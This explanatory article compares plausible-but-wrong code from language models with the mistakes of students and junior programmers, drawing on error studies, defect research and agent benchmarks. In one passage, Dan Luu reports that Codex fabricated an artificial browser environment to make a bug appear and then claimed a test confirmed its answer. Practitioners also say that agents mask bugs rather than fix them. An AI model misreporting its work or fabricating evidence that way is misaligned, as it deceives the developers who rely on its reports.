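# Plausible-but-wrong code from language models, compared with the mistakes of junior programmers

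## What is plausible-but-wrong code, and why compare models with junior programmers?

Plausible-but-wrong code reads well and passes the checks its authors run on it, but does not do what they needed. People have always written such code. The subject has grown because large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write much of the world's new code and often make this kind of mistake. For example, a program may run, pass its tests and use sensible variable names, but produce a wrong number.

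Programmers who work with these models often liken them to a junior programmer, meaning a professional in the first years of a software job. (Here, "beginner" means a student still learning to program.) The comparison matters because it suggests handling a model's code the way software teams have long handled a junior's. A senior colleague reads the junior's work before it goes live, explains what is wrong with it, and expects to explain less the next time. This routine should also work for models if they make the same mistakes as juniors, but if their mistakes are different, reviewers used to juniors' code will look in the wrong places.

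### How a model writes code

A language model writes code the same way it writes prose, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, a bracket or part of a variable name. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Training shapes the probabilities in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of existing text and code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely.

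Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a further round of both stages for a model already trained on plenty of code. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, says reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can score automatically became a major stage only in 2025 (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2025). In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, for example, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) of the training-data company Surge AI gave the model a share of the marks for each hidden test its change passed, so passing three tests out of twelve earned 0.25. On tasks that altered an existing project, a change that passed all twelve but broke one test of the old behaviour earned nothing.

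Much of this code now comes from coding agents, which Willison (2026) defines as systems where a model writes code and tools run or test it in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for one such agent, gives the example of fixing failing tests. The agent runs the test suite (the project's automatic checks), reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. So an agent, unlike a model without tools, gets some evidence about whether its code works.

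A session is one continuous run of an agent. A new session starts without the previous conversation, so only what was written down carries over. People write standing instructions in a context file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The agent can also save its own notes, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them load at the start of the next session. When the work is ready, it usually goes to the team as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before it joins the project.

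### Faults and failures

Programmers call almost any problem a bug, but the difference between a fault and a failure matters here. *Software Testing*, a chapter of SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, defines a fault as the cause of a malfunction and a failure as the effect on what the program delivers. A fault can remain in a program indefinitely without causing a failure.

*Faults, Errors, Failures*, lecture notes from the University of Virginia (Praphamontripong, 2026), gives an example of how faulty code can return a correct result. A function is meant to count the zeros in a list, but its loop starts at the second item instead of the first. It correctly returns 1 for the list 4, 6, 0, but it also returns 0 for the list 0, 4, 6, which contains one zero. The fault executes in both runs, but it changes the result only when the list begins with a zero.

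The notes give four conditions that must all hold before anyone observes a failure: the run has to reach the faulty line, the line has to leave the program in an incorrect internal state, that state has to spread to the output, and somebody has to be looking at the part of the output that is wrong. (Praphamontripong calls the incorrect internal state an "error", but this account uses the word as programmers more often do, for the message a program raises when something goes wrong.) In a silent failure, the wrong value reaches the output but the program carries on without an error message, so people find out only if somebody doubts the value.

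A fault can come to light at four points. The earliest is the compiler, which translates source code for the machine and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Agents handle these rejections well. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of code generation, found that compiler feedback let models repair simple, local problems such as missing imports and mismatched types. The models still often failed on edge cases, the unusual inputs at the margins of a task, and a compiler does not detect those failures.

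A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, so it catches a fault only if somebody chose an input that triggers it and wrote down the right answer. SWEBOK quotes computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The faults a test can catch also depend on its level. A unit test runs one function in isolation, often with stand-ins that always respond as expected in place of external systems, while integration and system tests run the parts together.

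After the tests, a colleague or, these days, another model reviews the change by reading it. Code that passes review goes into production, the live system with real users and data.

### An invented example

Suppose a chain of ten stores wants a nightly figure for average sales per store. One night each store sells 500 items, and the data feeds from two of the stores time out. In both versions below, `fetch_sales` asks a store's feed for its figure and raises an error if no answer comes. A beginner might write this:

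```python
def average_sales(stores):
    total = 0
    for store in stores:
        total = total + fetch_sales(store)
    return total / len(stores)
```

The plausible version is longer and looks more professional:

```python
def average_sales(stores):
    """Return mean sales per store, tolerating feed outages."""
    sales = []
    for store in stores:
        try:
            sales.append(fetch_sales(store))
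        except TimeoutError:
            sales.append(0)  # feed unavailable
    return sum(sales) / len(sales)
```

The beginner's version crashes at the first failed feed, and no report goes out. The plausible version catches the error, enters 0 for each of the two missing stores, divides 4,000 by ten and reports 400. The true average is 500, but 400 doesn't look wrong because sales could be that low on a slow day.

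| Where the fault might show | Beginner's version | Plausible version |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | No complaint | No complaint |
| Test with all ten feeds working | Returns 500 and passes | Returns 500 and passes |
| Test with two dead feeds | Crashes and fails | Returns 400; fails only if the test checks the number and expects a different one |
| Review | The reviewer may notice that nothing handles a timeout | The reviewer sees a timeout handled, and has to ask what the 0 means |
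| Production | Stops on the first night a feed fails, with a message naming the line | Reports 400 until somebody compares it with the stores' own figures |

If nobody tested for a dead feed, the fault in the beginner's version shows up the first night the feed fails, while the plausible version may run for months before anyone notices the problem.

The mistake is using zero when a request times out, which turns "no figure arrived" into "this store sold nothing". Catching the timeout is sensible, because networks fail. If one of the stores that sent no figure had in fact been closed that day, zero would have been right for that store and the same line would have done no harm, much as the miscounting loop does no harm with 4, 6, 0.

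The function also has no single obvious repair. It could average the eight stores that answered and say that two are missing, or it could refuse to give a figure. Which is better depends on what the managers do with the number, which the request did not specify. Requests seldom cover everything. Cursor built its own benchmark from its engineers' real sessions with agents, and reports that the median task description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it looked at. Whoever writes the code has to fill the gaps by asking or guessing. The plausible version contains a guess, and a test based on the same guess would list 400 as the expected answer and pass.

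### Who makes the comparison, and who rejects it

People compared models with junior programmers before the current agents existed, and they have done so in different ways. In May 2025 Willison quoted a developer whose model-written project declared the same method repeatedly in different files, as though ten "junior-mid developers" had worked on it without seeing each other's code. Skycak, in *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior...*, instead argues that the model has read a great deal and has real skill but lacks the context that people gain only from years of work in a field.

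The best-known version of this comparison is Andrej Karpathy's. In October 2025 he said of AI agents that "they just don't work", as The Decoder recalls in *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Over the next two months he went from writing about 80 per cent of his code by hand to leaving about 80 per cent to agents. On 26 January 2026 he wrote on X that the mistakes had changed from simple syntax errors, which a compiler catches, to "subtle conceptual errors that a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev might do"; *LLM Coding Notes* (Karpathy, 2026) summarises the post. He has since joined Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a move discussed in *What did @karpathy see / was shown?* (2026).

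In a longer extract quoted by atmoio in *There is no skill in AI coding*, Karpathy said the most common of these errors was the wrong assumption, where the model assumes something on the user's behalf and carries on without checking it. The zero in the sales function is one such assumption. He added that models do not ask for clarification, point out inconsistencies or object when they should.

This is one expert's impression after some weeks of heavy use, but later evidence supports part of it. Mehta and colleagues examined the failed runs of Kimi K2.7 Code, a model whose weights are public, on a benchmark of new features for existing projects. The failures were mostly near-misses, and the median failed run passed 86 per cent of the tests for the requested feature. Among the failures they read closely, relying on an unchecked assumption was one of four recurring patterns. They read only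 failures on tasks that the model solved after further training, so it is unknown how common the pattern is among all failures. The study included no junior programmers, so it supports Karpathy's account of what models do but does not test his suggestion that a hasty junior does the same.

Even people who repeat the comparison hedge it. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Addy Osmani adopts Karpathy's description almost word for word. He reports that on his own teams, some code looked right in review but broke three commits later, when somebody changed a neighbouring system. Yet he also writes that AI still makes mistakes "a competent junior wouldn't", which seems to conflict with the comparison.

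Others reject the comparison outright, for different reasons. *The LLM Is Not a Junior Engineer* (2026) objects that treating a model as a kind of colleague makes it seem more capable and reliable than it is, and insults real juniors. McCue, who uses coding agents every day, thinks in *Stop Treating AI Tools Like Junior Developers* that the comparison once overrated the tools and is now wrong in a different way, so that teams waste them on the wrong work. *Agents Aren't Juniors, They Are Amnesiac Spies*, on avdi.codes, argues that the decisive difference is that an agent never learns from a colleague's corrections.

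Jarkko Sakkinen, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, raised the objection most relevant to plausible-but-wrong code. Without mentioning Karpathy, he wrote that coding agents get things wrong, "mask bugs" and take the easy way out more often than any junior he had met. To mask a bug is to hide its symptoms and leave its cause in place, as the sales function does when it swallows the timeout. In Sakkinen's experience, juniors instead like to show off the most elegant solution they can find. He also called comparing agents with juniors a form of discrimination by age and experience.

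Sakkinen's evidence is personal, like Karpathy's, and people who replied to him described different experiences with juniors. One said he had only known juniors who took shortcuts. Another remembered juniors who had put in a hack while he was on holiday and dreaded him finding it, which he took as a sign that they cared. Sakkinen's standards are also unusually strict. He said in a separate post that even a 0.1 per cent chance of a kernel bug would be too much. He also said he had never really considered using AI to write kernel patches, so his experience of agents presumably comes from other work.

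Karpathy and Sakkinen don't quite contradict each other, because Karpathy describes the kind of mistake that agents make, while Sakkinen describes how often they make mistakes and cover them up. An agent could misread a request just as a hurried junior would, but produce something that hides the misreading far more often than the junior does.

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video and got a convincing one, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. But when he tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he couldn't. Codex had built an artificial browser environment in which the bug would appear. Luu comments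 that agents do things that would get a human fired immediately. He still went on to use them more, because the next change Codex named was the right one and the exercise had saved him a good deal of time.

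## What mistakes do beginners and junior programmers make?

Karpathy and Sakkinen both drew on their memories of junior colleagues. Researchers have also studied novices directly, but far more of that work covers students than professionals, as Begel and Simon (2008) pointed out in *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again*. Comparisons between models and "juniors" often mix up these two groups. Students are still learning what the language does, while junior professionals mostly know that and have more trouble with vague requests and large amounts of code that other people wrote.

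### Students' mistakes in Java

BlueJ, a program in which beginners write Java, records their work for researchers. In *37 Million Compilations*, Altadmri and Brown (2015) analysed a year of these records, covering more than 250,000 students around the world. Nearly half of the students' compilations, or attempts to get the compiler to accept their code, failed.

Altadmri and Brown searched the code for 18 mistakes, adapted from a list that earlier researchers had compiled by asking teachers which mistakes they commonly saw. Their software followed each file from one compilation to the next, counted a mistake when it appeared and timed how long it took to disappear. They capped this time at 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and counted deleting the faulty line as a fix. They found about 2.4 million instances of the mistakes.

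| Mistake | Share of instances | Median seconds to fix | Does the compiler reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched brackets or quotation marks | 33.1% | 17 | Yes |
| Calling a method with the wrong arguments, such as text where it needs a number | 19.4% | 58 | Yes |
| A path through a method that never returns the promised value | 14.3% | 37 | Yes |
| `=` (assign) where `==` (compare) belongs | 7.3% | 111 | Usually |
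| Ignoring the value that a method returns | 5.1% | 1,000 or more | No |
| Comparing text with `==` instead of `.equals` | 5.1% | 1,000 or more | No |
| Calling an object's method on the class itself | 3.6% | 48 | Yes |
| Leaving out methods that the class has promised to provide | 3.3% | 104 | Yes |
| Writing the types of arguments in a method call | 2.2% | 24 | Yes |
| A stray semicolon after `if`, `for` or `while` | 2.1% | 401 | No |
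| A stray semicolon after a method's header | 1.6% | 51 | Yes |
| `&` where `&&` belongs | 1.2% | 1,000 or more | No |
| Forgetting the parentheses after a method's name | 0.8% | 34 | Yes |
| Storing a method's result in a variable of the wrong type | 0.7% | 115 | Yes |
| `=<` for `<=`, or `=>` for `>=` | 0.2% | 12 | Yes |
| Commas for semicolons in a `for` loop | 0.1% | 36 | Yes |
| Using one of Java's reserved words as a name | under 0.1% | 22 | Yes |
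| Curly brackets around an `if` condition | under 0.1% | 26 | Yes |

The compiler rejects the three most common mistakes, which make up about two thirds of the total, and students usually removed them within a minute. It accepts four of the listed mistakes, which account for about 13 per cent of instances. (It also accepts `=` for `==` when the values are booleans.) For three of the four, more than half of the instances lasted at least 1,000 seconds or were never removed. Students removed the stray semicolon after an `if` faster, probably because its effect is easier to notice. The semicolon ends the `if` statement, so the next line runs whether or not the condition holds.

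Some of these long-lived "mistakes" were harmless. As Altadmri and Brown say, ignoring a returned value can be perfectly correct, for example when a method removes an item from a list and also hands the item back. Comparing text with `==` is a clearer case of a fault that lasts because nothing complains:

```java
String answer = keyboard.nextLine();  // the user types yes
if (answer == "yes") {                // false
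    startGame();
}
```

Beginners also write plausible-but-wrong code, such as using `==` to compare text in Java. `==` checks whether both sides are the same object in memory, while `.equals` checks whether they contain the same characters. Java keeps only one copy of any text written directly in the program, so if the student tests the game by writing `answer = "yes"` in the code, both sides are the same object and the game starts. It fails when a real user types the same word, because the typed text is a separate object.

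The study couldn't measure how often students make logic errors, which are mistakes in what a program computes rather than in how it is written. Software can find a logic error only by checking the program against what it was meant to do, but Altadmri and Brown's tools looked for set patterns in code from many different exercises. They would have missed a wrong formula or a loop that stops one item early, and nothing on the list matches the zero in the sales function. The 13 per cent is therefore a share of the listed mistakes, and the true share of student mistakes that get past the compiler must be higher.

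### Off-by-one errors

Researchers need to know the exercise to count logic errors. Rigby and colleagues counted one kind, the off-by-one error, in which a loop starts or stops one position away from where it should. They examined more than 22,000 submissions from 900 students to four C exercises. *Synthetic Students* (MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues, 2024) reports the Rigby group's figures and compares bugs written by GPT-4 with the student data.

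C numbers the positions in an array, or list, from 0, so an array of five items has positions 0 to 4. Rigby and colleagues sorted the errors into four types:

| What the loop does | In an array of five | Share of off-by-one errors |
|---|---|---|
| Runs past the end | Reads position 5 | 64.65% |
| Misses the first item | Starts at position 1 | 20.94% |
| Misses the last item | Stops at position 3 | 7.51% |
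| Starts before the beginning | Reads position −1 | 6.90% |

In about 72 per cent of the errors, the program reads outside the array. Java would raise an error and report the line. C does not check for this, so the program typically reads whatever is in the neighbouring memory. It may crash, add a meaningless number to the total and carry on, or give the right answer because the neighbouring value was zero. A beginner can therefore miss a mistake in C that Java would have reported. The fault in the zero-counting function from Praphamontripong's lecture notes is that it misses the first item.

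Students also find such errors hard to see. MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Logic Errors*, showed 964 students on a first-year C course three short functions, such as one that returns the largest value in an array. Each function came in a correct version and three faulty ones, and students had to list any errors they found. They identified the error in only 34.5 per cent of the faulty versions, but correctly reported no errors in 92.8 per cent of the correct ones. They saw only the code, without test results, so students who can run a program may do better.

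### Misconceptions

Some student mistakes are slips, like a forgotten bracket, while others come from misconceptions, which are wrong beliefs about how programs work. *Comparison of Three Programming Error Measures for Explaining Variability in CS1 Grades*, a 2024 paper on first-year programming courses, cites Pea's classic 1986 argument that programming errors result from misconceptions.

A misconception makes errors recur predictably. Students learn early that `==` compares two whole numbers correctly. If they conclude that it compares everything that way, they will misuse it whenever they compare two pieces of text, and each use will look right to them. One misconception can also cause errors that look unrelated. A student who thinks an array of five items has positions 1 to 5 will write a loop that misses the first item and runs past the end. Correcting the loop's last position fixes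 only the second error, and the student will repeat the mistake in the next program unless they learn that positions start at 0.

It is harder to tell from the code alone whether a mistake was a slip or a misconception. Altadmri and Brown thought that mismatched brackets were probably accidents, whereas repeated wrong arguments and missing return values more likely showed that students didn't understand. Their counts don't confirm this, because students who mismatched brackets did so between six and seven times on average, and students who passed wrong arguments did so about seven times. The time to fix is more informative. Students took 17 seconds to fix brackets and 58 to fix arguments, though the difference could reflect how clear the compiler's message was.

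Syntax errors, which break the language's grammar rules, peaked early in the academic year. Errors of type and meaning peaked later, perhaps because courses had reached harder topics. The number of students who mismatched brackets, relative to the number of compilations, fell as the term went on. This rate stayed fairly flat for most other mistakes, so students did not learn to avoid them completely within the year.

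### New graduates at work

By the time they start a job, graduates have largely stopped making the mistakes in the Java table, or can at least fix them quickly. In 2008 Andrew Begel of Microsoft Research and Beth Simon of the University of California, San Diego, published two papers on the problems new graduates have at work. They observed eight recent graduates, all in their first six months as developers at Microsoft, for a total of 85 hours over two months. Begel and Simon report in *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job* that the graduates could program, write design specifications and persist with a hard problem, but got stuck over communication, collaboration, technical matters, their own thinking and finding their way around.

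*The Struggles of New Graduates*, a set of notes on a talk Begel gave that year, reports that new developers were good at programming, design and trying several strategies when debugging. They were bad at working in a large existing codebase without written documentation, at reproducing bugs and at knowing when they were stuck. The notes attribute their problems mainly to poor communication rather than poor technical skill.

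Begel and Simon, in their chapter of *Making Software*, Oram and Wilson's 2010 collection of research on programming, describe asking for help too late as one of the main problems among the graduates they studied. Some believed they had to do everything themselves to look good to their manager, and tried to cover up gaps in what they thought they should know. This resembles Sakkinen's complaint that agents mask bugs, although the graduates were hiding their own ignorance from colleagues rather than a program's symptoms. It can still lead to bad code if they guess at what a request means.

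It is unclear how common this is. Brooker (2012), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes in *Expect Less, Get More?* that he felt the same pressure when he entered industry after a PhD, and he took the study as good evidence of a widespread problem. But Begel and Simon saw the belief mostly in people hired from outside the United States and not at all in US natives, and they warn that their sample was extremely small. Three of the eight participants had doctorates, so they were not typical juniors.

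Begel and Simon found a second belief more widespread: that new developers must fix any bug they see, and fix it the "right" way even when they have no time. This belief fits Sakkinen's description of juniors who write elegant solutions better than Karpathy's description of a hasty junior. They suggest that university courses encourage it, since students get their grades by meeting deadlines and seldom work in teams.

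One episode in the chapter shows that a problem that looks technical can be a communication problem. A new developer, called Vadim in the chapter, could not reproduce a bug and was trying to solve the problem with code. A colleague read the bug report with him and realised that it was ambiguous. They wrote to the report's author to ask what it meant, and the colleague, finding that the author worked in the same building, suggested going to see them.

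Later interviews suggest that these difficulties extend well beyond Microsoft. Craig, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Listening to Early Career Software Developers*, interviewed 20 developers at 15 companies, each with one to five years of experience. Their university assignments had come with precise specifications, and often with tests already written. At work, one said, "half the time we don't know what problem we're solving". Most had spent much of their time, especially in the first months, on legacy code (old code that the team must keep working), and almost all of these developers had struggled with it. They also had trouble finding out which colleague understood which part.

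Another developer in the study had never had to worry at university about fault tolerance, which means keeping a service running when part of it fails. The beginner's version of the sales function lacks fault tolerance, so it stops when a store's feed times out. Someone could leave university without learning to ask what should happen then if every assignment assumed that the data would arrive.

These studies describe what juniors find difficult. None sorts the faults in juniors' code into types, as Altadmri and Brown did for students, so they can't confirm or refute Karpathy's description of the errors a hasty junior makes.

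### Experience and defect rates

Researchers can use project histories to study whether less experienced developers introduce more bugs. After somebody fixes a bug, they can trace the repaired lines back to the bug-inducing commit, the recorded change to the code that introduced those lines. They can then compare the developers who made bug-inducing commits with those who made the other commits. This method counts only bugs that somebody found and fixed, so it leaves out silent failures that nobody has noticed.

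Most of this work finds that experience helps. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) reports that, in most of the projects it covers, developers with more commits and more active days had a smaller percentage of buggy commits. In *Do time of day and developer experience affect commit bugginess* (2011), Tan, Lam and Eyolfson studied about 250,000 commits to the Linux kernel and PostgreSQL. They found that developers who committed daily wrote commits that were less buggy than other developers' commits, and that commits made between midnight and 4 a.m. were significantly buggier.

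But the number of commits measures familiarity with a project as well as general skill. *Ownership, Experience and Defects* (Rahman and Devanbu, 2011) tried to separate the two by looking at who had written the code that later needed repair. An author's experience with the particular file mattered more than general experience. *Don't Touch My Code!*, by Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, found a similar pattern at Microsoft in Windows Vista and Windows 7, where the number of low-expertise developers involved was related both to faults before release and to failures afterwards. These are correlations, and teams may give newcomers different work, but both results suggest that unfamiliarity with the code is a large part of the problem.

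*Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2020) examines programming that doesn't involve unfamiliar code. Its data come from 1,356 developers who each wrote the same ten programs on a training course between 1995 and 2006. A typical program was 100 or 200 lines long and took an afternoon. Developers used the language they were most comfortable with, and received the formulas, required test cases and worked examples. Under these conditions, developers with more years of experience did not work faster or produce fewer defects. Earlier studies had disagreed about the effect of experience. One linked the first few years of experience to better performance, while another found that years of experience poorly predicted both productivity and quality.

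The course had no legacy code to understand, vague requests to interpret or colleagues to track down, which are most of what new graduates say they struggle with. Its developers also recorded their own defects, so any they never noticed are missing. Even so, the result fits with Rahman and Devanbu's, and both suggest that years of programming may matter less than knowing the code at hand.

If so, experienced developers should also have trouble when they move to new code. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (Ju, Sajnani and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 32 developers who had just joined a new team at Microsoft, about a third of whom had transferred from within the company. The transfers also had to learn a new codebase, new tools and who was responsible for what. Newcomers looked for answers in the documentation before asking anyone, and found it easier to ask their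 assigned mentor than other teammates. Settling in can take more than six months, even for people who already worked at the company.

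## Which mistakes do language models make, and how do they differ from human ones?

A coding agent starts every session new to the project. If people make many mistakes because they don't know the code, agents should make similar ones, and to some extent they do. They often finish only part of a job, or change one part of a system without updating the parts that depend on it. Other mistakes look less human, such as calling a function that doesn't exist.

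Researchers who have compared model-written code with human-written code disagree about which contains more faults. But most of them counted warnings from automatic checking tools, which rarely detect code that is tidy but does the wrong thing.

### Five kinds of mistake

Researchers sort models' mistakes into different categories, but five kinds come up repeatedly: misreading the request, missing an edge case, using an interface that doesn't exist, fixing only part of a problem, and breaking something elsewhere. The examples below are invented and all concern customer reviews in an online shop.

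Suppose somebody asks for a product's ten latest reviews, best first. A model might misread the request and write this:

```python
def reviews_to_show(reviews):
    best_first = sorted(reviews, key=lambda r: r.stars, reverse=True)
    return best_first[:10]
```

The function sorts all the reviews by star rating and returns the top ten, however old they are. It should have picked the ten latest and then sorted those. If the product has ten reviews or fewer, both methods give the same list, so a test with so few reviews passes.

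A developer quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how agents fail their users, had a similar experience on a real project after asking for a couple of REST endpoints, which are addresses where a web service answers requests. The code looked reasonable and included validation and basic error handling. Integration tests showed that it never split long results into pages, silently ignored a parameter that the specification explicitly mentioned, and accepted invalid IDs.

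*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), a review of 126 studies, describes an online survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who used models. Respondents said that bugs caused by the model misunderstanding a request were harder to fix than others, because the code was so far from what they had asked for that they had to prompt the model again or rewrite much of it by hand.

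Any programmer might miss the edge case in this function:

```python
def average_rating(reviews):
    return sum(r.stars for r in reviews) / len(reviews)
```

The code works until the shop adds a product that nobody has reviewed. The length of the list is then zero, and dividing by it raises an error in Python.

An invented interface looks like this:

```python
reviews.sort_by("stars", descending=True)
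```

Language models can invent parts of an interface, the set of functions and arguments through which one piece of code uses another. Programmers call these inventions hallucinations. For example, a model might call `sort_by` on a Python list, which has a `sort` method but no `sort_by`. The name sounds right partly because Ruby, another programming language, has a method with that name. According to Gao and colleagues, studies most often report functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs, such as crashes. They add that researchers attribute a substantial proportion of both to hallucination.

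An invented interface is usually found quickly, because the program stops the first time it reaches the line that uses it. An agent that runs its own code can read the error message and correct the call. When the model can't run code, people can often help by adding information to the prompt, as the survey's respondents found.

For a partial fix, suppose a customer reports that the page for an unreviewed product crashes. The agent repairs the function behind the page, but the shop's weekly email has its own copy of the calculation:

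```python
def page_rating(reviews):
    if not reviews:
        return None
    return sum(r.stars for r in reviews) / len(reviews)

def email_rating(reviews):  # the same fault, still here
    return sum(r.stars for r in reviews) / len(reviews)
```

The customer mentioned only the page, so the agent has done what they literally asked for, and a test of the page passes. But the email will crash the next time it includes an unreviewed product.

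A change can also break code that the agent never touched. Programs depend on invariants, which are conditions that the rest of the code assumes will always hold. In this example, the shop keeps its list of reviews in date order, and a function in another file depends on that:

```python
def best_reviews(reviews):  # new
    reviews.sort(key=lambda r: r.stars, reverse=True)
    return reviews[:3]

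def latest_review(reviews):  # old, in another file
    return reviews[-1]
```

The new function correctly returns the three best reviews, but `sort` reorders the list itself rather than a copy, so the last item is no longer the latest. The shop then shows its lowest-rated review as the most recent one, without an error. Someone who reads only the new function has no reason to object to it. Using `sorted`, which makes a copy, would have avoided the problem.

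### How often models make them

No single set of percentages covers all five kinds of mistake, because researchers give models different tasks and sort the failures differently. The mistakes also depend heavily on the size of the task.

In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) examined small programs that seven models wrote for programming-contest problems, mostly taken from the PROBE benchmark's data. They included only the 86,726 programs that didn't compile or that raised an error while running. Of these, 52,669 failed to compile. Rust accounted for 23,416 of the compilation failures and Java for only 6,996, although the models were given the same problems in both languages. Rust's compiler enforces stricter rules, so a model can look much more error-prone in one language than in another.

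A programming teacher would recognize many of the causes, such as undeclared variables, missing imports and mismatched types. But these results aren't directly comparable with those for Java students. Nogueira and colleagues wanted broader categories, so they removed the one for missing brackets and other delimiters, whereas mismatched brackets and quotation marks made up a third of the students' mistakes.

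Their study also provides little evidence about plausible-but-wrong code, because it excludes every program that ran normally but gave a wrong answer. Most of the seven models were small or are now old, and they worked without tools. A current agent would see the compiler's message and usually fix a missing import before anyone else saw the code.

Agents working on larger systems fail in other ways. *CrossSWE* (2026) is a benchmark whose tasks each require matching changes in several repositories, the separate stores where teams keep parts of a system. The researchers read failed runs and assigned each a main cause. The most common was inconsistency between repositories, for example when one part sends data in a form that another doesn't accept. This caused 44.2 per cent of failures for the GPT model they tested, 41.2 per cent for Claude, 40.7 per cent for GLM and 29.2 per cent for DeepSeek.

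Incomplete work caused another 29.4 per cent of Claude's failures and about a quarter of GLM's and DeepSeek's. The rest came from breaking behaviour that had worked before, from faulty logic and from unhandled edge cases. Every task in *CrossSWE* spans several repositories, so agents have unusually many chances to make them inconsistent, and the share of failures from inconsistency would presumably be lower in everyday work. Still, the result fits the findings on people working in unfamiliar code.

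*Pairing Matters* (2026) looks at how lightweight coding agents fail at repairing bugs. Reviewers sorted 1,100 failed runs into five types. In 35.1 per cent of them, the agent kept repeating itself without progress or used up its budget, somewhat like the new graduates at Microsoft who didn't know when they were stuck. In 32.9 per cent, it submitted a wrong or incomplete fix. One sign of this type was that the agent edited at least one of the same files as the correct solution but failed the tests. Such a fix is harder to recognise as a failure than an agent repeating itself, because it looks much like a correct one.

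These percentages describe failed runs only, so they don't show how often developers meet each kind of mistake. Surveys give a rough idea. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65 per cent of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time, and 57 per cent found it very or extremely demanding to deal with uncertainty about whether an agent's output was correct and complete. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), where practitioners described their problems with AI tools, code that overlooked the project's requirements or context came up 23 times, and incorrect, fabricated or irrelevant output came up 20 times. Developers can report only the mistakes they noticed, so both surveys probably underestimate subtle mistakes.

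### Direct comparisons with human code

To compare models with people fairly, researchers need code that both wrote for the same purpose. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took Python and Java functions from more than 17,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They gave each function's docstring, a programmer's short description of the function, to ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder as the task. The resulting dataset contains more than 500,000 samples of human and model code.

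They then looked for defects with static analysis tools, which check code against a list of rules without running it. After removing style rules, they used 350 rules for Python and 226 for Java. The models had about 4,000 fewer defective samples than the human developers in Python, but about 22,000 more in Java.

The types of defect differed too. Models more often left unused variables or debugging code in place, or assigned values to variables incorrectly. Human code more often had complicated control flow (the branches and loops that decide which line runs next), flawed algorithms and poorly handled exceptions. Cotroneo and colleagues link the human problems to the way large projects deteriorate as many people change them over time.

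*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, appears to contradict the Java result. The researchers gave GPT-4o Python problems from programming websites and checked its solutions with SonarQube, another static analysis tool. They concluded that the model's code had fewer bugs than human solutions and would take less effort to fix, although on the hardest problems it sometimes had serious structural issues that the human code did not.

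The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Santa Molison and colleagues tested only Python, and in Python Cotroneo and colleagues also found fewer defective samples from models. The disagreement is between the Python and Java results, and some of it may come from the tools. The Python tool had 113 rules about how pieces of code interact, while the Java tool had 12. The Java tool had more rules about the design of classes and objects, including one that flags a missing `@Override` label, even though adding it doesn't change the program's behaviour.

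The human code also came from different settings. People write contest solutions to pass a set of tests once, so they have little reason to tidy them up. Functions in a shared project have to be clear enough for other people to maintain. The same model can therefore look better when compared with contest code than with project code. Santa Molison and colleagues also included human solutions to the same problem in some of their prompts, so in those cases the model had answers to work from.

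A more serious difficulty is that a static analysis warning is often not a fault in the sense used here. One of the Java rules flags any method with too many branches, even if it always gives the right answer. The function that picked the ten best reviews instead of the ten latest would get no warning for that mistake, because the tools don't compare the code with the request. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used static analysis to find 484,366 issues in AI-written changes to public projects, of which only 6.0 per cent concerned correctness.

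Code that draws fewer severe warnings can still be wrong more often. In the GPT-4o study, Santa Molison and colleagues trained one version of the model further on 240 problems with human answers. Its code drew fewer of the most severe warnings, but it solved only 47 per cent of problems on the first attempt, against 86 per cent for the version that had sample solutions in its prompt.

### A larger comparison, and the effect of length

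*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) extended the earlier comparison to C and to 787,562 pairs of functions, each made up of a human function and one that a model wrote from its docstring. The models' functions had roughly half as many lines and branches as the human ones, and resembled one another in style. They also had more repetitive problems, such as unused parameters, which are values that the caller passes to a function but the function never uses. An unused parameter may be harmless, but it can also mean that the function ignores something the caller asked for.

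How the models' code compared with human code on security depended on the programming language. In Python and Java, the models' code had more security warnings than human code, and more severe ones. In C, it had fewer severe warnings about memory-safety faults, such as reading past the end of an array.

The difference in length makes it hard to compare totals. If a person's function has 20 lines and one warning, and a model's version has 10 lines and one warning, the warnings per function are equal, but the model's code has twice as many per line. Improta and colleagues argue that because the functions are paired, any difference can be attributed to authorship. But the human programmers knew the surrounding project and might have added lines over the years to handle problems not described in the docstring. The models received only the docstring, so their shorter code could result from missing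 context as much as from how models write.

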